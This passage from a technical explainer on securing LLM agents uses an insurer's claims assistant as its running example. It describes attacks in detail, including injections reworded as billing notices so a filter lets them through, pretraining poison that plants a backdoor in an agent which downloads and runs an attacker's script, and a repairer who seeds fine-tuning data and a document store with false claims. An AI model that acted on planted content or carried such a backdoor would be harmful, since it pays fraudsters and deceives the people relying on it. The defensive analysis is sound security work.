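For this reason, the 2026 edition also calls for token counting, hard caps on spending, and circuit breakers that stop an agent from looping or starting too many further tasks. The insurer might allow 20 searches per claim and pass any claim that needs more to a person. Some complicated but genuine claims would reach that limit.

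If the insurer caps the assistant's spending with a single monthly budget, an attacker can use it up in the first week and shut the assistant down for the rest of the month. Separate limits for each claim and sender reduce this risk, although an attacker with many email addresses can get around the sender limit.

Limits on payments work in the same way. OWASP points out that logging and rate limits don't prevent excessive agency, but they do reduce the damage and give staff time to notice it. Suppose the assistant can make 300 payments a day of up to £200 each, and the insurer takes three days to discover a fraud. The most it could lose is

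300 × £200 × 3 = £180,000.

If the fraud depends on changed bank details, and the insurer allows only 10 automatic payments a day to recently changed accounts, the maximum falls to £6,000. The limit also delays payments to some customers who really have changed banks.

### Which abilities are dangerous together

Willison's lethal trifecta gives developers a simple design rule against data theft: remove at least one of its three elements.

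Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, also covers attacks that move money or change records. In a single session, an agent working unsupervised should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check.

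The claims assistant has all three properties. It has to read emails, and it needs the customer's policy to assess a claim. The insurer could remove the third property by having the assistant only draft replies and payments for staff to send, but that would lose most of the time it saves.

Another approach divides the work between two models. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, in which a privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output and gives the privileged model only a label for it. For example, the quarantined model might summarise an email, and the software would store the summary as "result 1". The privileged model could then instruct the software to send result 1 to a claims handler without reading the summary.

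This design keeps an attacker's instructions away from the model that chooses the actions, but the results that model uses may still be false. For example, if the privileged model requests the account number from a forged invoice and then pays whatever account is stored in "result 2", the money goes to the fraudster, even though the number never enters the privileged model's input.

### One claim through CaMeL

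CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this weakness by recording where each value came from. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request, and a special interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against security policies.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so the insurer couldn't use a policyholder's email as the request. Its own software would have to supply one, such as "Settle claim 4471 and pay the account on file." The program might look like this, with "ask_reader" standing for a question to the quarantined model:

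```
claim   = get_claim(4471)
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", claim.invoice)
cause   = ask_reader("What caused the damage?", claim.email)
account = get_account_on_file(claim.policy_number)
if covers(claim.policy_number, cause):
    pay(account, amount)
```

1. The privileged model writes this program after seeing the request and the list of tools, but not the email or invoice.
2. The interpreter runs the program and sends the invoice to the quarantined model. That model reads the planted paragraph and may believe it, but it can only answer the question about the total.
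3. The interpreter records that the amount came from the invoice and the account came from the insurer's records.
4. Before the payment, it checks the insurer's policy. The account must come from the insurer's records, and an amount taken from an invoice is acceptable up to £200. Both conditions hold, so the policyholder receives the £180.

The planted paragraph fails because nothing in the program looks for an account number in the invoice. If the privileged model had written a worse program that took the number from the invoice, the interpreter would have recorded the invoice as the number's source, and the policy check would have blocked the payment. But CaMeL cannot check whether a value is true, only where it came from, so the fraudster could still make the quarantined model report a total of £195 instead of £180, or describe a slow leak as a burst pipe.

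*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the CaMeL researchers' own results on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was meant to stop succeeded.

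*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a much larger drop in task completion when testing CaMeL with five models on three of AgentDojo's groups of tasks. Attacks succeeded in at most 1.8% of cases, but even when there was no attack, the models completed only 26% to 53% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% without it.

The difference is probably partly due to the models. The earlier result came from OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, and writing a correct program in advance is harder than deciding one step at a time. But DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of tasks without a defence and only 38.6% with CaMeL, so a model that is good at the tasks can still do badly within this design.

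Some tasks don't suit a program written in advance. If a policyholder's email about a burst pipe also mentions a stolen bicycle and a change of address, the program for claim 4471 has no steps for the theft or the new address. The privileged model can't add any, because it never reads the email.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL uses information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and carries the labels through each calculation. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), also applies it to agents. One label records integrity, meaning whether the data came from a trusted source, and another records confidentiality, for example as a list of who may read the data.

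When the system combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result *z* gets the more cautious version of each label:

integrity(*z*) = the lower of integrity(*x*) and integrity(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ means that only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the claims assistant drafts an email to the policyholder using the policyholder's file and a note from the neighbour's claim. The policyholder and staff may read the file, while the neighbour and staff may read the note. Only staff are on both lists, so the system blocks the email. It does this whether an attacker caused the mistake or the retriever returned the wrong note.

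FIDES lets the model choose its steps as it goes, rather than requiring a complete program at the start, and the software checks the labels before each sensitive tool call. However, one untrusted email in the context window can make everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, which would block legitimate payments too. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text outside the main model's context where possible and refers to it by name, much as the dual-LLM pattern does.

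All these designs depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A user can also paste an attacker's text into a request, where the system will treat it as the user's own words. The insurer is most likely to mislabel data in its document store. If it labels everything there as its own data, the fraudster's invoice becomes trusted as soon as someone files it.

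### Ten defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues didn't test designs that restrict an agent's actions. Ma and colleagues included four such designs among the ten defences in their AutoDojo study.

AutoDojo starts with known injections and uses a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to improve them. The model receives each injection's success rate, infers the likely type of defence and writes a new version. It repeats this six times. The attacker can't see the defence or the user's exact request, and each injection has to work for several different requests. A fraudster who plants one invoice and waits is in a similar position.

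The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily fooled model. The attack success rates are shares of test cases.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
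| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program and checks where values came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard and CaMeL both stopped every static attack, but only CaMeL also stopped every adaptive one. Progent and ROPE let a few attacks through but kept most of the agent's usefulness, a tradeoff many companies would prefer. Several of the researchers who ran these tests also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be valuable.

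One attack on PIGuard closely resembles the burst-pipe fraud. A user asked a banking assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. The static version of the attack contained an obvious message to the assistant, and PIGuard removed it. AutoDojo rewrote the message as a billing notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard found no sentence that looked like an instruction, and the assistant paid the attacker.

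A provenance check would catch this, but it may also block a legitimate bill, because the correct account number is in the same file. The insurer avoids the problem only because it already has its customers' account numbers.

AutoDojo's attacker was fairly weak, succeeding in only 1.8% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks did far better against the same model, so the low rates for Progent and ROPE might rise under a more persistent attack. CaMeL's result is more reassuring because it also has a structural explanation, which is that an attacker can't change where a value came from by improving the wording.

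### Vague requests and harder tasks

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work better when the user leaves more decisions to the text the agent reads. With no defence, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 87.5% when the user left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 test cases.

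"Deal with this email" is a request of that kind, and it is roughly what the insurer asks of the claims assistant. The insurer could make the task more precise by first sorting emails into types, then giving the assistant a fixed procedure for each, such as "assess this water damage claim", and sending unusual emails to staff. An attacker might get an email misclassified, but could then cause only the actions permitted for that type.

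More open-ended tasks also made the defences much less usable. On AgentDyn, a second set of tests, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate without an attack fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with Progent, but only to 43.3% with ROPE. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, but they cite the AgentDyn paper's finding that CaMeL completed no tasks and let no attacks through. A defence can block every attack by stopping the agent from doing anything, so an attack success rate means little without the completion rate.

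### A closer look at Progent

Progent checks the name and details of each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and can update them during the task. Ordinary code enforces them. An attacker who can't fool that code might try to fool the model instead.

Narisetty and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Their adaptive injection described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. Across three runs, attacks succeeded an average of 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded less often, at 2.6%.

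This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one adaptive attack by hand and didn't improve it after it failed. They suspect its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would lower the success rate even without Progent. The averages also include a group of office tasks in which no attack worked even without a defence. In the banking tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one, at 3.7% against 1.9%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle, but they are open about these limits.

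The drawbacks are clearer. The agent completed 45.2% of its tasks under attack without Progent and 27.1% with it, and Progent made each task take about 15 times as many model calls. An insurer with a few well-understood procedures could avoid much of the extra computing by writing fixed rules itself.

Those rules would need testing too. If the insurer forgets to require that the account come from its own records, the check will approve the fraudster's payment every time. If the rules are too strict, staff will face a queue of blocked claims and may start approving them without reviewing them.

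### Leaks and false answers that get past the checks

Information can escape through a side channel, without appearing in any message. Suppose a program reads a private file and requests an outside web page only if the customer has made a claim for theft. Whoever runs the web page learns about the claim from the request alone. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in its own system, including one in which an attacker learns something from whether the program stops with an error. The insurer can reduce this risk by limiting outside connections, but tracking every indirect clue would make the system more complicated and harder to check.

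False answers are a bigger concern for most companies. Controls on tool calls do not stop an attacker who only wants the assistant to write something misleading, and the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from those the system protects against. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of attack is often easier, too.

If a dishonest repairer's report causes the claims assistant to treat a slow leak as a burst pipe, a claims handler who follows the assistant's advice will pay the claim. The handler will have the proper permissions, the money will go to the correct account, and every check will pass.

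OWASP's 2026 entry on misinformation recommends checking a model's claims against authoritative, current sources before anyone acts on them. The assistant could show the relevant policy clause and the repairer's own words beside its recommendation, and the insurer could require a second source, such as photographs, for larger claims. These checks take the handler longer than accepting the assistant's answer. They also work only if the policy clause is genuine, which the insurer can't assume if outsiders can alter its document store.

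## How poisoned training data changes a model

Poisoned training data changes a model's parameters, and the change remains after the data is deleted. This makes poisoning harder to undo than a prompt injection, which stops working once someone deletes the text that contains it.

During training, software compares the model's predictions with each example and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the example's text more likely. The software treats poisoned and genuine examples the same way. If enough poisoned examples shift the parameters in the same direction, the model learns what the attacker wanted.

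### Damage, bias and backdoors

An attacker can use poisoned data to make a model worse in general, to bias it on one subject, or to give it a backdoor. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning covers all three.

General damage is the easiest to notice. If the home insurer fine-tuned its claims assistant on thousands of files with scrambled decisions, the assistant would do badly on ordinary test claims and the insurer wouldn't deploy it. A bias affects only some answers. For example, the assistant might recommend one repairer whenever a customer asks about a leaking pipe, but handle everything else correctly. With a backdoor, the assistant would go wrong only when its input contained the trigger, such as an odd phrase in an invoice.

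The line between a bias and a backdoor isn't sharp. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe triggers that are themes or languages instead of fixed words, and suggest treating any pattern that an input can match as a trigger. By that definition, a question about a leaking pipe is a trigger too. In practice, they differ in who sets off the behaviour. Customers ask about leaking pipes every day, so the insurer might notice the bias, but nobody will type a meaningless ten-character string by accident.

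Backdoors can threaten a model's integrity, privacy and availability. The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy. When an email contains the trigger, a backdoored claims assistant might pay an excluded claim or attach a neighbour's file to its reply. It might also produce nonsense, which would make it unavailable to anyone whose email contained the trigger.

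Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without an attacker. In tests by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples weakened some models' safety training. If an insurer's assistant becomes less cautious after fine-tuning, poisoning is therefore only one possible cause.

### A definition of a backdoor

Let *f* be the trained model, *x* an ordinary input, *T*(*x*) the same input with the trigger added, and *B* the set of outputs the attacker wants. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, define the attack success rate as

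ASR = P(*f*(*T*(*x*)) ∈ *B*),

which is the probability that the model gives an output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. For the backdoor to stay hidden, P(*f*(*x*) ∈ *B*) must be close to zero, and the model's answers to ordinary inputs must be about as good as those of a clean model.

The trigger can be outside the user's message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* extends the definition to a whole agent, so the trigger can also depend on retrieved documents, memory or the available tools. It could be a date, a combination of topics, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several messages. Testing the claims assistant's model in a chat window would therefore miss a backdoor that needs the payment tool to be connected.

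### Where the poison enters

An attacker can try to poison pretraining data by publishing web pages or editing existing ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that training datasets take from Wikipedia. This would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public dataset. The attacker can't be sure which pages a developer will collect or keep, and has to act long before the model exists.

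In fine-tuning data, each example pairs a request with the answer the model should learn to give. Companies download these datasets from public repositories, pay outside contractors to write them, or assemble them from their own records. A dishonest contractor could write both the request and the answer. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

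Preference data records which of two answers to the same request a person preferred. An attacker can add a trigger to some requests and swap which answer is marked as preferred, so that the model learns to favour the worse answer when the trigger is present. Developers use preference data in two main ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on it directly. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then trains the main model to earn high scores, usually with an algorithm called PPO. With the older method, the poisoned data affects the main model through the reward model's scores.

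### 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more documents.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The larger models received proportionally more clean text. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a short trigger.

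The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack still worked on the larger model, even though its share of poisoned data was more than 20 times smaller. A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so more clean text does little to teach the model a different response to it. The researchers also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

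The researchers also continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when each training step contained many, perhaps because it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments. Strings that looked similar to the trigger didn't set off the backdoor.

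The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. This is the more relevant result for the insurer, which can't assume that a large archive of genuine claims will offset a few hundred poisoned ones.

The study doesn't establish that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and the researchers measured it before the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. The largest model they poisoned was also small by commercial standards.

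The researchers also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data, which a real attacker would find difficult to do. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says access to training data was already a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents. An attacker certain of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. The finding that the required number of documents stays roughly constant is therefore more important than the number itself, because it means developers can't rely on growing datasets for protection.

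### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make a finished agent take a harmful action. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used only clean data to train the models into agents that answer requests by writing commands for a computer to run. This later training consisted of fine-tuning on command-line tasks and general instructions, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software could check.

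The backdoor's command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same command can steal files one month and delete them the next.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Users at that company would supply this trigger themselves by mentioning their own folders, and it also worked with paths that weren't in the poisoned data.

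Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and answered with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as forum answers or software release notes, and stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. The technical documents worked much better. With the file-path trigger, they succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught a habit of responding that later training overwrote, whereas the technical documents taught something closer to a belief, which later training did nothing to correct.

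The table shows the results for the technical documents after all the clean training. The 32-try figures give the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once, and the single-try figures give the share of all attempts that did. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Parameters | File path, 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
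|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The single-try figure better describes the risk when one employee makes one request. For the largest model, the chance of producing the command in one try is about one in two with the file path and less than one in fifty with the rare string. The 32-try figure is more relevant to an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. The rare-string successes were concentrated on certain prompts. If the tries had been independent, the model would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of prompts, instead of 10.5%.

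Results also varied widely between training runs. With the file path, the 32-try rate for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker who poisons web data gets only one run, which the developer chooses, and can't know in advance how well the attack will work.

The two triggers are hard to compare directly because the requests also differed. The file-path prompts asked for help setting up a system, and an example mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare-string prompts asked for unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had changed, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the command suited the request. Testing setup requests that contain a different company's path would help show how much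 the name itself mattered.

Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the training, the poisoned models chose the right command slightly more often than the clean one (67.2% against 64.6%) and matched the full correct answer slightly less often (11.5% against 11.9%). They never wrote the attacker's command on the standard command-line test. When the researchers removed the rare string from the prompts used to test the backdoor, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers.

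Testing the model before fine-tuning could also have given false reassurance. The 32-try rate for the file path then ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across runs of the largest model. After fine-tuning, once the model had learned the format in which an agent receives requests and replies, the rate averaged 92.0%.

### Much weaker results at lower doses

A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens. If the poisoned documents were about as long as those in the lower-dose tests, Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 of them, about 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the gibberish study.

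The attack almost disappeared with less poison. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, the 32-try rate was 20.0% at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The single-try rate with 2,500 documents was 0.07%. The slight rise in the 32-try rate from 50,000 to 2,500 documents is probably chance, since each dose had only one run. With 250 documents, the agents never wrote the command in any test, at any model size or with either trigger.

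The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may stay roughly constant as a model grows, but in these results it depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much later training the behaviour must survive. The command-running backdoor may not follow the constant-count pattern. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens had a 32-try rate of 20.8%, compared with 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. These figures also come from single runs, so they are only a reason to doubt that the pattern holds for this backdoor.

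It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. At the full dose, attacks succeeded more often as model size increased, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs. But size made little difference in the gibberish study, and Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability across several fine-tuning attacks, some of which failed completely on newer or smaller models.

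Both pretraining studies were laboratory demonstrations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, in which a dormant implant, a later trigger and an agent's access to other systems combined to cause widespread damage.

### When clean training removes a backdoor

Sanderson and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result. They planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests when the request included an ordinary-sounding phrase. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught the models to refuse gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

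Both studies included preference training, so that alone doesn't explain their different results. Hu and colleagues used DPO with safety comparisons from the same public collection, and their 32-try rate for the file path fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

The content of the comparisons probably matters more. They reward a model for refusing harmful requests, the opposite of what Sanderson's backdoor made it do. They don't train the model on which command to run when a file path contains a company's name. The clean command-line examples in Hu's study were closer to the backdoor's behaviour, but presumably few, if any, contained the trigger. If this explanation is right, clean training removes a backdoor when it trains the model to respond differently to the kind of request that activates the backdoor.

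The studies also differed in other ways that could explain the result. Hu's backdoor came from hundreds of thousands of varied documents during pretraining, while Sanderson's came from a small number of fine-tuning examples with one fixed phrase. A useful test would plant both behaviours in the same pretraining data and then apply the same clean training. Souly and colleagues describe previous findings on persistence as inconclusive, although one study found that a gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning and DPO.

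Preference training helps only if its own data is clean. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs used to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack always succeeded. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples alone had no effect after clean DPO. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs alone had almost no effect, but the same poison worked in larger models that already had the backdoor from fine-tuning.

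The researchers call this the "single-attacker illusion", because testing each stage separately makes the threat look negligible. The name suits their PPO results better than their DPO results, since testing the DPO stage alone would have revealed a serious problem. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs, with clean fine-tuning, gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. The researchers treat 1.5% as the same total budget as 0.5% plus 1%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the attacker would not be changing the same number of examples.

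They also conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their evidence is mixed. In the two-stage tests, poisoned preference data preserved the backdoor, but no clean stage had deactivated it beforehand. In a three-stage test, they put clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO, and the later poison did not restore the backdoor. A company with reliable preference data may therefore get more protection from it than the word "deactivates" suggests, at least against backdoors that contradict that data.

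### When clean data makes poison work

Clean data can also strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with no effect on their own could create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind.

In the study's main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The 5,000 examples it produced contained no German words. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated output if both started from the same parameters. But when the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then fine-tuned another fresh copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the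 German instruction. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never did so for other names.

The main problem was the lack of clean lists, rather than too few poisoned ones. Without clean lists, using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time, and training for longer on the original 5,000 didn't help. The name and the number task always appeared together in the poisoned lists, so the data didn't show which of them went with German. The model apparently associated German with the number task, which had no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists contained the same task without German, so the name became the better predictor of German.

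The researchers describe this with a simple statistical model. The share of the hidden behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants represent the model's tendency to stay as it was, expressed as imaginary examples without the behaviour: *a* examples that contain only the task, and *c* that contain only the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give

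1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

on their own. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples gives

1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%.

These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match isn't independent evidence. The formula explains why the type of clean data matters. If *q* is 0, adding more clean data has no effect, and German answers did fall to 0% when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions. The formula also explains why a minimum amount of poison is necessary. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones.

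The effect also appeared in an image classifier, which learned to misread digits marked with a white patch far more often after the researchers added correctly labelled digits without the patch. The increase was smaller for harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, all with a system prompt that asked only for a passing grade. With these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were harmful, compared with 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data. The language experiments all used small models trained on data the researchers had constructed, and nobody has yet shown the effect in pretraining.

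This can be reconciled with the finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because more clean data may add little once a model has enough contrast to identify the trigger. Souly and colleagues had built that contrast into their data. Their fine-tuning sets always contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and only those with it were answered rather than refused. Their poisoned web documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and gibberish.

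A company therefore can't show that a suspicious batch of training data is safe by fine-tuning a test model on that batch alone. The same examples may affect a model differently when combined with the rest of the company's data.

### A repairer poisons the claims files

Each example in the home insurer's fine-tuning data contains the customer's email, the repairer's invoice and the claims handler's decision. Outsiders therefore write much of the text, but unlike the attackers in most of these experiments, they don't write the answer, which is the handler's decision.

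Poisoning a model is harder when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. Suppose a dishonest repairer puts the same unusual name for a routine pressure test in every invoice, hoping the assistant will learn to approve any claim that mentions it. If the claims are all valid, the model can learn to approve them based on the damage they describe, without relying on the name. Clarke and colleagues describe the same difficulty in older attacks on image classifiers, where the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels.

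The repairer therefore needs some bad decisions in the files. He might phone the claims handlers and persuade them to pay for slow leaks, which the policy excludes. The training data doesn't include the calls, so the files show only that the insurer paid for slow leaks when the invoice contained the phrase and refused to pay when it didn't. The refused claims are genuine and correctly decided, but their contrast with the paid claims links the phrase to approval.

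At five claims a week, the repairer could plant 260 examples in a year. If the insurer fine-tunes on 20,000 claims, that is 1.3% of the data. Sanderson's backdoor needed only 90 examples before preference training, so 260 could be enough, although none of the studies tested an attacker who controls only the invoice. A dishonest claims handler could do this much more easily, because he could write the decisions himself.

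The repairer could also aim for a bias that needs no special phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models mention a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever they performed a particular writing task. They tested 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Eleven of the models, each in its most vulnerable setting, included the chosen content in more than 70% of answers. The average across all models and settings was 38.8%. The content appeared in about 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and benchmark scores changed by about one percentage point.

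A repairer who wants the assistant to recommend his firm would be attempting something similar. But the task in the main results was writing poems, and none of the 1,000 clean examples involved that, so nothing in the fine-tuning data competed with the poison. The insurer's files, by contrast, contain many genuine claims about leaking pipes that mention other repairers. He might do better with a rare type of job, such as repairing lead pipes, if his own invoices make up most of the training data on it.

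Suppose the phrase attack works. The new assistant does well on the insurer's test claims, because almost none of them contain the phrase. A customer then sends in the repairer's invoice for a slow leak. The invoice contains no instruction for a filter to find and no false account number. The assistant decides that the policy covers the damage and pays.

The controls outside the model still limit the loss. The money can go only to the account on file, so the repairer has to rely on customers to pass it on. On larger claims, however, the assistant will give the claims handlers the same wrong advice.

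The next round of fine-tuning will include the assistant's own wrong decisions, so the repairer will no longer need to telephone anyone.

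## Poisoned document stores, agent memory and third-party models

The repairer who poisoned the home insurer's claims files had to plant examples for a year and wait for the next round of fine-tuning. He could get a similar result much sooner by planting one false report in the document store, because the claims assistant might read it the same afternoon. An attacker can also poison the assistant's memory, or a model or tool that the insurer gets from someone else. None of these attacks requires access to the training data.

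### How a planted passage gets retrieved

Software makes a document store searchable by splitting each document into passages and using a separate model to compute an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An embedding often has a thousand numbers or more. Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases* describes databases built to hold millions of embeddings and find the ones nearest to a new one.

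"Nearest" often means the highest cosine similarity. If **q** is the embedding of the customer's question and **p** is the embedding of a stored passage,

similarity = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|).

Here **q** · **p** means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |**q**| is the length of **q**. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

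This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers each to show how the ranking works. Suppose a customer asks whether the policy covers a slow leak, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). Every embedding here has length 1, so the similarity is **q** · **p**.

| Stored passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The repairer's planted report | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| The policy's exclusion for slow leaks | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
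| The clause on stolen bicycles | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.60 |

If the retriever returns two passages, the model receives both the false report and the genuine exclusion, and its answer could follow either. If the retriever returns only one, the model does not receive the exclusion. The retrieval calculation does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

The repairer can raise his report's rank by repeating the question he expects customers to ask. The genuine exclusion may rank lower because a lawyer wrote it and might have used "gradual seepage" where a customer would write "slow leak".

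Being retrieved is only half of the attack, since the passage must also change the answer:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval).

To succeed, a poisoned passage must be retrieved and then change the model's answer. If the retriever returns it 90% of the time and it changes the answer in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 45% of the time. Text that only repeats the question would rank well but contain no false information that could change the answer, while a convincing forgery of a policy notice might never rank high enough to be retrieved.

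### PoisonedRAG and newer models

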